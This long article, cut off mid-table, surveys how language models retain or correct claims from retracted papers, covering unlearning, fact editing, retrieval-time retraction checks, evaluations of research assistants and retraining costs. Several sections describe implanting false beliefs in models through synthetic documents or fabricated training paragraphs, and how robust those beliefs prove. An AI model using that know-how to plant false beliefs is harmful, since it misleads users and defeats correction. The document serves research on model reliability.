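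The third kind of answer is common after unlearning. Paul and colleagues give five examples in which OLMo gave the opposite of the original answer after every method they tried. In one, a computer-science paper had found that a certain weighting of job skills favours specialised skills over generic ones. After unlearning, the model answered that the weighting favours generic skills. The paper was sound, so the new answer was wrong. Reversing a retracted paper's claim would usually be just as unfounded.

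Scores below chance also suggest that unlearning can leave knowledge of a false claim in the model. Llama trained with NPO on the second set of questions about retracted papers gave exact answers to just 1.8% of them. Random guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions and a quarter of the four-option ones right. Some of the failures may have been garbled replies, but a model that reliably picks the wrong option is still using what it learned about the claim.

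The tests handle the case in the last row of the table badly. One score that researchers use on TOFU measures how much of the forgotten answer's wording reappears in the model's reply. A reply that repeats the claim to report its retraction would score as badly as one that endorses it, so tuning a model to this score would train it not to mention retractions.

To test whether a model rejects a claim, researchers would have to ask about the claim's standing as well as its content. They could ask whether the study has been withdrawn, ask a question that assumes the finding is true, or paste in the abstract and ask for advice based on it. Unlearning offers little help with the last test, because a model can stop producing the green coffee claim on its own without learning any reason to reject it when a user supplies the paper. To reject it then, the model needs to have learned about the retraction,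 through further training or through knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer about one fact.

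## Can a model be taught that a claim was withdrawn?

A developer can leave a false claim in the model and teach the model that it was withdrawn, so that the model reports both the green coffee study and its retraction. The three main ways to do this are editing one fact in the weights, training the model on new documents about the retraction, and labelling withdrawn documents in the training data. A model can learn to state a new fact fairly easily, but getting it to apply that fact when it answers other questions is much harder.

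### How knowledge editing works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, the best-known editing method. ROME treats part of one layer of the network as a lookup table. When the model processes the name of a subject, this part receives a list of numbers, called the key, and multiplies it by a table of weights W. The result, called the value, carries information about the subject to later layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps of an edit. To change the capital of France from Paris to Rome, the program:

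1. Records the key k that the layer receives at the last word of the subject, "France".
2. Searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Rome".
3. Adds a small change Δ to the weights so that k now produces v.

In its simplest form, the change is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

With the new weights, k produces Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The output for any other key k′ changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀk′/kᵀk. The other subject's facts therefore stay the same if that fraction is zero, and receive a tenth of the change if it is 0.1. ROME's full formula also limits changes to the outputs for keys that are common in ordinary text.

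This precision is the main advantage over fine-tuning on the new sentence. Fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, taught it the new fact every time but made nearly 90% of its answers about neighbouring subjects wrong.

Editing a model requires a subject and a new answer, so it suits restated financial accounts, where a company's 2020 revenue might change from $100 million to $70 million. A retraction usually withdraws an answer without supplying another. If a paper about a drug is retracted, the developer can edit the paper's status in the model, but what the model learned about the drug may stay the same.

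### One retraction and three dependent questions

If a developer edits a model to answer "retracted" when asked about the status of the folinic acid trial by Panda and colleagues, three of the model's other answers should also change.

| Question | Answer before the retraction | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the status of the largest trial of folinic acid in autistic children? | Published | Retracted |
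| How many randomised trials of the drug in autistic people still stand? | Five | Four |
| Does folinic acid reduce the symptoms of autism? | Probably | Nobody knows, because the remaining research is weak |

The number of children in the trial, 77, should stay the same.

RippleEdits, a benchmark for knowledge editing, contains questions of this kind. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), a researcher edits a model to name a different sibling for the musician Prince. The model should then give the new sibling's profession but still name the same person as Prince's mother. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit, a later editing method, on 100 edits. The edited model answered every question correctly when the question used another name for the subject. It answered 48% correctly when questions combined the new fact with another fact about the new answer, and 21% when they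 asked for a logical consequence. It answered none correctly when questions described the subject indirectly, as "the largest trial" does in the table.

Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9% of the benchmark's questions about knock-on effects, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can answer them correctly by copying.

Fine-tuning does better on the first question in the table, because the answer is the word the model learned to say. To answer the second and third questions, the model has to use the retraction to work out a different answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this kind of question by teaching models that a person had changed citizenship and then asking who led that person's country. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time and already knew most of the second facts, such as who leads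 Japan. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, they combined the two correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 51–54% for facts from their original training.

Shi traced the failure to the order in which a network processes a question. The middle layers identify which country "her country" refers to, and later layers use the result to find its leader. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" near the end of this process, while the middle layers still represented the old country. When Shi replaced the middle layers' activations for "her country" with their activations for "Japan", one model's accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%.

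Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the model's internal state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e is the original model's state when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Training with this term raised accuracy on the combined questions to 62–71%. However, Japan is a familiar country with a ready-made internal state to copy. A trial's status may not have one, and Shi didn't test corrections of that kind.

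Another option is to edit the dependent facts at the same time. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) did this, and its method scored 9.4% higher than the best competing method on questions with two to four steps. But someone has to list the dependent facts first, and for a widely cited trial the list could be long.

### Withdrawing evidence but keeping the conclusion

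The third question in the table is the hardest because the answer depends on the remaining evidence. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) isolates this difficulty with a simple task. A model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if no candidate does, the one with the highest score. The user says B has priority, so the model picks B. The user then withdraws that statement. If B also has the highest score, B is still the right choice.

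When evidence was withdrawn, ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights answered correctly 93.1% of the time if the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time if it should stay the same. In the second case, they often dropped the conclusion along with the evidence. Writing out brief reasoning raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only 8.6 percentage points on this task and an average of 3.2 across four tasks. Fine-tuning helped much more on the kind of task it covered, but only modestly on others.

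Park and colleagues withdrew the evidence during a conversation, so models might respond differently to a retraction they learned about in training. If they respond the same way, a model that learns of the folinic acid retraction could start answering that the drug doesn't work, even though the retraction doesn't show that.

### Training on documents about the correction

Synthetic-document fine-tuning teaches a model a new claim by training it on thousands of machine-written articles, textbook pages and reports that treat the claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive instruction in the model's prompt. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to "gravity follows an inverse cube law".

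The team measured how deeply a model "believed" a claim in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related work? After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the claim survive a challenge? The team told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
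- **Internal representation.** Does a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal numbers for ordinary true and false statements, sort the claim with the true ones?

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without its consequences. The prompt made the model use the claims in related tasks, but the model often stopped relying on them when challenged. The claims from synthetic documents usually passed all three tests unless they contradicted basic knowledge, as the gravity claim did. Longer reasoning made almost no difference.

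This is encouraging for a developer who wants to implant a correction. A retraction resembles the plausible recent events in the study, since it contradicts part of the training data but nothing basic about the world. The results also suggest that a correction made through a prompt or a single edit could fail when a user argues for the original claim.

The documents need to be varied. *Believe It or Not* reports that a model trained on paraphrases of one text answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. For the folinic acid retraction, a developer could generate documents such as a revised review, a pharmacist's advice to a parent, and an exam question about the remaining trials.

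Doing this for every retraction would be expensive. The team's usual set of 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate. Generating a set for each of the 63,000 papers in the Retraction Watch database would cost about $5 million and produce 1.26 trillion tokens, more than FlexOlmo's base model was trained on. Models usually began to learn a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a smaller set might be enough, but a developer would still have to choose the retractions that matter most.

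Heavy training on one subject can make a model bring it up in unrelated conversations. Models trained on false trial results for the ALS drug Relyvrio sometimes mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this, as did starting each document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without such precautions, teaching a model about a retraction might have the same effect.

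### Why a warning on the document may not work

Putting a retraction notice at the top of every copy of the paper before training would be simpler, but the evidence that this would work is poor. Slocum and colleagues added a sentence to each synthetic document saying it was meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also specified which parts were false. Neither warning did much to weaken the model's belief in plausible claims, although it could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. In a separate experiment, models trained on documents labelled as fictional at both ends identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

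A model may learn a false claim despite a warning in the document because it is trained to predict every word, and the warning accounts for very few of them. Training on the rest of the text still makes the model treat the false claim as more probable.

The wording of the denial may matter. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that a flat statement that a document was false had little effect on models. A denial from a credible expert, or a note attributing the document to a known fiction writer, weakened their belief in the claim significantly more. Retraction notices name a journal and usually give reasons, so they may work better than the researchers' warnings.

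Slocum and colleagues found one reliable way to stop a model absorbing a claim. They trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend a false claim was true, then removed the instruction before testing. Other researchers have left the training documents unchanged and modified the weight updates that the documents produce. The resulting models flagged the claims as fictional about 91% of the time.

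### Teaching a model which labels to trust

A warning might work better if the model has already learned that documents with that warning tend to be wrong. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2023) tested whether ordinary training could teach this.

Researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the person under that alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, the first used only when the definition agreed with the answers and the second only when it didn't.

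In a second stage, the team trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. One third of the definitions had the reliable tag, one third had the unreliable tag, and one third had a tag that was new to the model. This stage had no questions, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one, because it had learned to absorb more from text with the reliable tag.

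The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with the size of the model. The tag also had to predict reliability, since it made no difference when half the definitions with each tag were correct. This is a problem for a single "retracted" label, because some retracted papers report sound results. A model would probably learn more from labels that separate fabricated data from plagiarism or duplicate publication.

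When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this result, and they note that they used only toy datasets.

Later, larger studies have tested parts of the idea. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each web page's address before its text during pretraining, then left the addresses out for the last 10% of training. The models learned more from the same amount of data. But scrambled addresses worked too, so the benefit came mainly from grouping pages by source, and the test doesn't show that the models discounted unreliable sites. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that such labels helped with long prompts but not short ones, and many questions about a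 drug are only a sentence long.

Slocum and colleagues varied whether their synthetic documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. This had no strong effect on what the 70-billion-parameter model learned. Their result doesn't contradict the experiment with tags, because they never trained the model on evidence that some of these sources were wrong.

A model may also need many examples to learn a label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat anything inside a special tag in the prompt as true. The models' belief rate for facts not included in the training rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after 100 training facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. Developers have enough retracted papers to try the reverse, training models not to treat claims labeled "withdrawn" as true. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, notes that existing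 models trained with source labels are small proofs of concept and suggests training more capable ones.

### Models that don't take back a wrong answer

A model that has learned about a retraction can still repeat the withdrawn claim in a longer answer, and would then have to notice and correct the mistake. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested how often models do this with ordinary factual errors. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it gives her birthplace correctly in a separate conversation. The researchers collected such errors from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and let each model continue writing after its wrong answer.

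The models took back few of their wrong answers, from a low of 1.5% to a high of 26% for a Llama model on one set of questions. Yang and Jia then trained a classifier on the models' activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the models' own mistakes, it was poor at detecting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would take it back. When a model made an error, its activations often represented the error as true, even though the correct fact was available elsewhere in the weights.

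Shifting these numbers towards "wrong" made the models withdraw more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. Fine-tuning worked better because it made the internal signal match the facts more closely.

The study left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves as they work. For other models, the results suggest that asking "Was the green coffee study retracted?" is too easy a test. A developer should also ask for a diet plan and check whether the retracted study appears in it.

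### Should a model remember a fraud?

The main argument for having a model remember a withdrawn claim, along with its retraction, is that such claims keep circulating. A patient may paste in the abstract of a retracted trial, and a new review may pool its results. A model that has learned about the retraction can warn the patient and question the review, although current models seldom recall retractions. Forgetting has to be repeated, because the next crawl of the web will probably collect the paper again.

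The warning has to be explicit. In an experiment for *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated false statements after reading a model's response to them. When the model disagreed indirectly, both English and German speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 29% of the time. When it refuted the statement explicitly, this rose to 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers, which is still less than half.

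The main argument against having a model remember a withdrawn claim is that the claim can affect answers to questions that never mention it. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, added invented paragraphs to the training data of a model with eight billion weights. One stated that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago. The model then used the number 79 for mammals' running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. After training on 200 differently worded versions of a paragraph, the model still retained its content 10,000 training steps later. Paragraphs that used the same key words in an unsurprising way faded much faster, which is worrying if fraudulent papers tend to report surprising results.

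Sun and colleagues erased most of the invented material by periodically keeping only the largest weight changes and undoing the rest. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a follow-up with 1,320 texts, describes two methods that let a model keep new information while reducing its spread into unrelated answers by 50–95%. These methods could let a model remember a fraud with fewer side effects, but they work during training, when the fraud may still be undiscovered.

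A model can also repeat the gist of a false story without its details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer who checked for that number would have missed the other eight.

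In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capital cities and then corrected it with true statements. The corrected model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But when a program used the model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards, it succeeded only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With a model given the same correction but no earlier false training, the program succeeded 88.4% of the time. The program rarely picked the old false capital, so the failures reflected a general loss of reliability rather than continued belief in the false claims. When the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, as web data often does, the corrected model scored 82.7%.

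These results show that a model can correctly answer a direct question about a correction and still apply the correction badly. They don't show that unlearning the claim would work better, since current unlearning methods often leave traces of the claim or damage related knowledge. None of these experiments compared the two approaches on the same claim. Researchers could do that by taking two copies of a model, making one unlearn a retracted finding and teaching the other that the finding was retracted. They could then test both with questions that depend on the finding, a pasted abstract and a practical task.

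Until someone runs that comparison, remembering a withdrawn claim seems the better choice for an assistant, because it can explain to users what happened to the claim. A model that outputs only a score can't warn users, so its developer should correct or remove the bad records. Even an assistant will miss the retractions that journals issue after its training cutoff, nearly 5,000 a year at the current rate.

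## Can checking sources at answer time make up for bad training data?

Software can use retrieval to find retractions that journals issued after a model's training cutoff. When someone asks a question, a program searches the web or a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The model's weights don't change, so a claim it learned from a fraudulent paper can still appear in the answer. The search can also return the fraudulent paper itself, so the developer has to add a separate check for retractions.

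### Looking up a paper's status

Suppose someone asks whether the word "soy" on a label changes how food tastes, and the search returns a 2002 paper on that question by the food researcher Brian Wansink and his co-author S.-B. Park. The check has four steps:

1. List the papers that the answer relies on, in this case the one by Wansink and Park.
2. Find the paper's DOI, either in the document or by searching for its title.
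3. Look up the DOI in a record of retractions, such as the Retraction Watch database. The entry gives the date and reason, and identifies the journal's notice, which has a DOI of its own.
4. Change the answer, either by leaving the paper out or by reporting its retraction.

Ordinary software can find the DOI and look it up without relying on the model's memory. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay recommends that ordinary software also add the word "retracted" to the citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model repeating it.

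A retracted paper gets through if any of the four steps fails. The record of retractions can be the weakest part. Bakker, Reardon and colleagues, in *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*, tested how many of the retracted papers in each of several health databases carried a label saying so. PubMed had labelled 94.6% of them, Embase.com 40.6% and PsycINFO 34%. If the other three steps each work 95% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, a check that uses PubMed's labels catches

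0.95³ × 0.946 ≈ 81%

of retracted papers. The same check with PsycINFO's labels catches 29%.

### Where the check fails

If a model answers that green coffee extract reduces obesity and cites no source, the program has no paper to look up. An invented reference causes the same problem, although Yao and colleagues report that searching for one of DeepSeek-v3's invented titles sometimes led to the real retracted paper. A loose title search could find the retracted paper in some of these cases, but it could also match the wrong one. Developers could instead keep a list of claims from retracted papers and compare each answer with it. Someone would still have to check whether other studies support any matching claim.

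A program can find the right paper and still miss its retraction if it reads an old copy. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test of three AI research assistants on a study of the cancer drug tamoxifen. The journal had retracted the study on 12 May 2025, and the publisher's page had a red banner, but SciSpace supplied a copy without one. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chatbot about a retraction, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." A paper's text won't include a retraction notice unless someone has replaced the file since the retraction.

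Users also upload their own copies of papers. Tay uploaded a retracted paper to ChatGPT (running o3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for a summary. Neither mentioned the retraction, even when he used a copy with "RETRACTED" stamped across each page. o3 could search the web, but it didn't check for a retraction when asked for a summary. Tay proposes extracting the DOI from every uploaded file and looking it up automatically.

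An index can be out of date or wrong. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 databases, covering 85,392 items in total, and found that they widely disagree about which papers are retracted. Frequent updates help with recent retractions. Covidence, a program for writing systematic reviews, refreshes its retraction alerts every 12 hours. But refreshing an index doesn't add retractions that its source has missed.

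Finally, the program may retrieve the warning but leave it out of its answer. Tay found that Scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarised a paper without a warning, although their search results labelled it as retracted. In the tamoxifen test, Elicit linked to a copy of the study with the retraction stamped on every page, but its summary didn't mention the retraction.

Tay's tests also show that one success is weak evidence that a tool reliably catches retractions. Ai2 ScholarQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, reported the retraction of a famous paper on mentoring but summarised a little-discussed retracted paper without any warning. Tay thinks it had picked up the first retraction from later articles that discussed it. Undermind, another research assistant, missed the famous paper's retraction but caught the other, apparently because its record of the little-discussed paper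 had "RETRACTED" in the title. OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" tools, which search the wider web, reported both retractions.

### Reviews that pooled a retracted trial

A systematic review can repeat a retracted result without being retracted itself, so looking up the review's DOI won't reveal the problem. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health treatments, has checked the studies in all 9,500 of its reviews. Just under 1% include retracted papers in their analyses, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane reviews* (2026).

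One of these is a review of antioxidants for reduced fertility. In December 2023, a program that checks for citations of retracted work found four retracted papers in it. Cochrane added an editorial note a year later, and until then an assistant that checked only for notices on the review would have treated it as sound. Seven of the studies in the review have now been retracted and two more have expressions of concern. The next update will exclude all nine.

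An assistant could also check every study that a review cites. The library search at the University of Stirling already warns readers when an article cites retracted research. But most such citations don't affect the article's conclusions, and Cochrane gave low priority to retracted papers that a review had excluded or mentioned only as background. If every article that cites a retracted paper carried a warning, readers would soon ignore the warnings.

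A review's conclusion may still hold after a study it used is retracted. Cochrane's 2016 review of antiestrogens for women with polycystic ovary syndrome included four studies that journals later retracted. The review team found that removing them wouldn't change the overall findings, and Cochrane published a note with this result and details of each study. An assistant that finds such a note can cite the review and explain why its conclusion still stands.

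### Nine tools and 15 retracted papers

The broadest test of finished products is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published in May 2026. Researchers at the Medical University of Graz tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones, and gave each tool five tasks per paper:

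1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, given its title and authors.
4. Say whether it has been retracted.
5. Explain why it was retracted.

The team asked every question twice and counted vague answers, such as "heavily criticized", as wrong. A tool got credit for a paper only if it completed all five tasks correctly.

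| Tool | Papers with all five tasks correct, of 15 | Papers included in overviews without a warning, of 15 | Ratings that changed on repetition, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

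The three tools built for research came last. The Graz team suggests that several of them search fixed private databases that aren't regularly synchronised with sources such as PubMed, whereas ChatGPT and Claude search more widely. This fits Tay's experience with the deep research tools. If a database holds papers without their retraction notices, a tool that relies on it also can't explain why a paper was retracted, so it couldn't get full marks on any paper.

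The overview scores are harder to interpret because a tool passed if it didn't mention the retracted paper. Copilot's low count of two could mean it screened out retracted papers or that it failed to find them. When the team later gave the tools keywords from sound papers, the tools found the target paper in up to 90% of cases, but these were newer versions.

For sound papers, the researchers asked only for overviews and lists, so the study doesn't measure how often a tool would wrongly report a retraction. A tool that called every paper retracted would have got the fourth task right each time. The fifth task assumes that the paper was retracted, and a chatbot asked the same question about a sound paper might invent a reason for the retraction.

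Fifteen papers are too few to show whether ChatGPT 5 or Claude performs better. The selection was probably also easier than a random one, since it included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, whose retraction was one of the most widely publicised in medicine.

### What toolmakers changed

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review gave four research tools questions based on the 21 retracted medical-imaging papers from Weikuan Gu's study. None of their answers mentioned a retraction. The magazine then asked the tools' makers about the omissions.

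| Tool | Retracted papers used, of 21 | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | It had started using retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | The tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. |
| Perplexity | 11 | It does not claim to be 100% accurate. |
| Elicit | 5 | It removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted, and was still gathering other sources. |

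When the magazine retested Consensus in August, the tool cited five of the papers, down from 18. This is the best evidence that better retraction data helps, although it comes from one product and a small set of papers that the company may have known about. The Graz team tested the July 2025 version of Consensus, so the tool's poor score in that study may predate some of the improvement.

Elicit's reliance on OpenAlex looks reasonable, since the index had marked nearly all the retracted papers in Gracia's sample, but its results in the two tests suggest that other parts of the check were failing. Elicit's (2026) update log lists dozens of changes up to 30 September 2026, and none of the headings mentions retractions, though the company may have improved its checks without announcing it. Its new research agent also uses the open web and users' own files, where unlabelled copies of retracted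 papers are more common than in a curated index.

Tay reports that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant remove retracted papers from their search results, and he recommends this as the default for academic tools. The Graz researchers agree for tools that support research, but they point out that users of general chatbots may want retracted papers for historical reasons and need them clearly labeled rather than removed. Filtering also can't help someone who already has the paper, so a tool that hides retracted papers in searches should still report a retraction when a user names or uploads one.

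No toolmaker or outside team seems to have repeated these comparisons on the 2026 products. The newest evidence is a much smaller test.

### ChatGPT and the soy-label paper

In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper by Wansink and Park as "the most directly relevant" study and described it as peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

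They then asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein found on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT chose a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation". The journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. Other researchers had cited it 529 times, including 60 times after the retraction, so a search that favours heavily cited papers would probably rank it highly.

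Two questions can't establish an error rate, and McIntosh and Agrawal don't say which version of ChatGPT they used or whether it searched the web. But the soy-label retraction was more than nine years old, so the training cutoff doesn't explain the omission. McIntosh and Agrawal had also asked for trustworthy research, and that kind of request should prompt a model to check its sources.

The two retractions call for different answers. According to the journal's *Retraction Statement* (2017), the 2002 soy-label paper had "major overlap" with an article published in 2000. Wansink was the first author of both, as Retraction Watch's *First retraction appears for embattled food researcher Brian Wansink* notes. The statement doesn't allege false data. Readers should therefore stop counting the soy-label paper as a second confirmation of the 2000 finding, but its retraction isn't evidence that soy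 labels have no effect. The TIGIT paper's data were falsified, so readers have no reason to rely on its results.

### What a good answer contains

A useful answer about a withdrawn claim includes the claim, its status, the date of withdrawal and the publisher's reason. It also covers what independent evidence remains and what the assistant couldn't check. Tools can already get much of this information. For example, Clarivate displays Retraction Watch's reasons for retractions in its Web of Science database.

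Suppose that someone asks the soy-label question on 1 December 2026. The assistant finds the retraction notice, but it can't confirm the status of the 2000 article, and its search finds no taste test by another team. It could answer:

> Mentioning soy on a product's label may make people rate its taste lower, but the evidence I found is weak. Brian Wansink and colleagues reported this effect in 2000. Wansink and S.-B. Park published a similar paper in 2002, but the journal retracted it in April 2017 because it overlapped heavily with the 2000 article. The retraction notice doesn't say the data were false, but another journal later retracted a different soy study by Wansink for unreliable data. I found no test of the effect by another team, and I couldn't confirm the current status of the 2000 article. I checked these sources on 1 December 2026.

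The answer should link to the retraction notice and to a source for the other retraction, which BuzzFeed News reported in *Food Scientist Brian Wansink Is Getting Yet Another Paper Retracted*. The date of the check matters because people save and forward answers, and a paper's status can change the next day.

Remaining evidence can confirm a result only if it doesn't depend on the withdrawn work. The 2000 article shares an author and much of its content with the retracted paper, so it can't confirm the result. A review that pooled a retracted trial can't confirm that trial's result either, unless its authors have recalculated the effect without the trial.

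An assistant should also distinguish between finding no retraction notice and being unable to look for one. If it has searched by DOI and found nothing, it can write that it found no notice as of the date of the search. If it has only an uploaded file with no title or DOI, it should write that it couldn't check. It should write the same for most news reports, because publishers keep no shared list of withdrawn stories.

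A study may be unreliable even if a search finds no notice about it. Cochrane warns that its reviews may include problematic studies that no journal has retracted, and it encourages authors to assess them with INSPECT-SR, a tool for judging whether a trial is trustworthy. When a journal has published an expression of concern but hasn't reached a decision, an assistant should say so. Cochrane's fertility review will list its two studies of this kind as "awaiting classification", separately from the seven retracted ones.

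These details would be excessive in an answer that doesn't need the withdrawn paper. If someone asks for a healthy diet plan, a plan based on sound studies is more useful than a history of the green coffee retraction. If the user mentions green coffee, the assistant should explain what happened to the study.

### Calling sound work retracted

A false warning can do as much harm as a missed one. A patient might stop an effective treatment after a chatbot wrongly reports that the main trial was retracted. Someone writing a systematic review might leave out a sound trial and change the pooled result. Researchers whose paper is wrongly flagged could also come under suspicion of fraud. Slides on problematic studies, hosted by the National Academies, include a warning about false accusations "with severe consequences". That warning concerns human reviewers, who check far fewer papers than a chatbot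 used by millions of people.

The risk is greatest when a model answers from memory. Thelwall's open models made few mistakes on ordinary papers, but the chatbots in Metze's test did much worse on Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers. Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might paste in a reference list, as Metze's team did, to save time.

Small tests can miss this problem. Yao and colleagues found no false alarms among 20 sound papers, but a chatbot that wrongly flags 14% of sound papers would still make no mistakes on 20 of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Future tests need many more sound papers, including some by authors who have had other papers retracted, and researchers should ask the same direct questions about sound and retracted papers.

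Looking up an exact DOI should prevent most false alarms. A title search can match a different paper with a similar name, and even an exact match in the Retraction Watch database may be a correction or a reinstated paper rather than a current retraction. Some retractions also come with a replacement. One of the 15 papers in the Graz study was a large 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 and republished with a corrected analysis. If an assistant reported only the retraction, readers wouldn't learn about the corrected version.

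An assistant should call a paper retracted only if it can link to a notice about that exact paper, and it should take the reason for the retraction from that notice. If it has only a vague association between an author and a scandal, it can suggest that the user check the journal's page, but it shouldn't add that suggestion to every citation.

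## When should a model be retrained, patched or withdrawn?

An assistant that looks up retractions can warn users about a fraudulent trial while its weights still contain the trial's claim, so the developer has some choice about when to repair the model. The developer can wait for the next planned retraining, retrain sooner, patch the product with a warning, or withdraw it until a corrected version is ready. The choice depends mainly on how much harm the false data does each day and how much each response costs.

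### Schedules, triggers and withdrawal

Retraining on a schedule is the easiest to organise, because one run and one round of tests cover every correction that has arrived since the last run. But it delays corrections. If a lender retrains its credit model every 90 days, a correction that arrives at a random moment waits 45 days on average.

A trigger is an event, such as a fall in accuracy, that starts an extra run. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how US banks monitor for such events. They compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and consider adjusting or redeveloping the model if its performance differs meaningfully from what they expected.

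However, a drop in accuracy is a slow trigger for retraining when the data is fraudulent. A business loan can take years to fail, so a lender may not see the damage until long after a company has restated its accounts. If the recorded outcomes are also false, as they may be in Gerald Piosenka's collection of photographs, measured accuracy may never fall. Notices about the data should therefore be triggers too, but they can't all start a new training run, because new retractions arrive every day.

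Withdrawal ends the harm at once, but users also lose whatever the model was doing well.

### When to act early

Let h be the expected harm per day that a repair would prevent, T the number of days until the next planned run, and C the cost of acting now. The developer should act now if

h × T > C

The figures in the next two examples are invented.

A lender uses a model to decide on loans to small businesses. Some companies in the training data had made up their sales figures, and as a result the model makes two bad decisions a day. These cost $1,500 each on average, or $3,000 a day. The next planned training run is 90 days away, so waiting would cost $270,000. An extra run would cost $60,000, including tests, so the lender should retrain now. If the planned run were less than 20 days away, waiting would be cheaper.

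A general chatbot has learned from a retracted trial that a supplement works. It answers 2,000 questions a day about the supplement, and 1% of the people who ask then waste $50 on it, so the daily harm, h, is $1,000. The next model is due in 120 days, so waiting for it would cost $120,000. Retraining from scratch now would cost $50 million, so the developer should wait.

A cheap warning would reduce the harm from both models. The lender could tell its loan officers to check reported sales against bank statements in borderline cases. Suppose this takes $100 of staff time a day and prevents 90% of the harm. Suppose also that the chatbot's developer could prevent 80% of the harm by spending $5,000 on a retraction check for questions about the supplement.

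| | Credit model | Chatbot |
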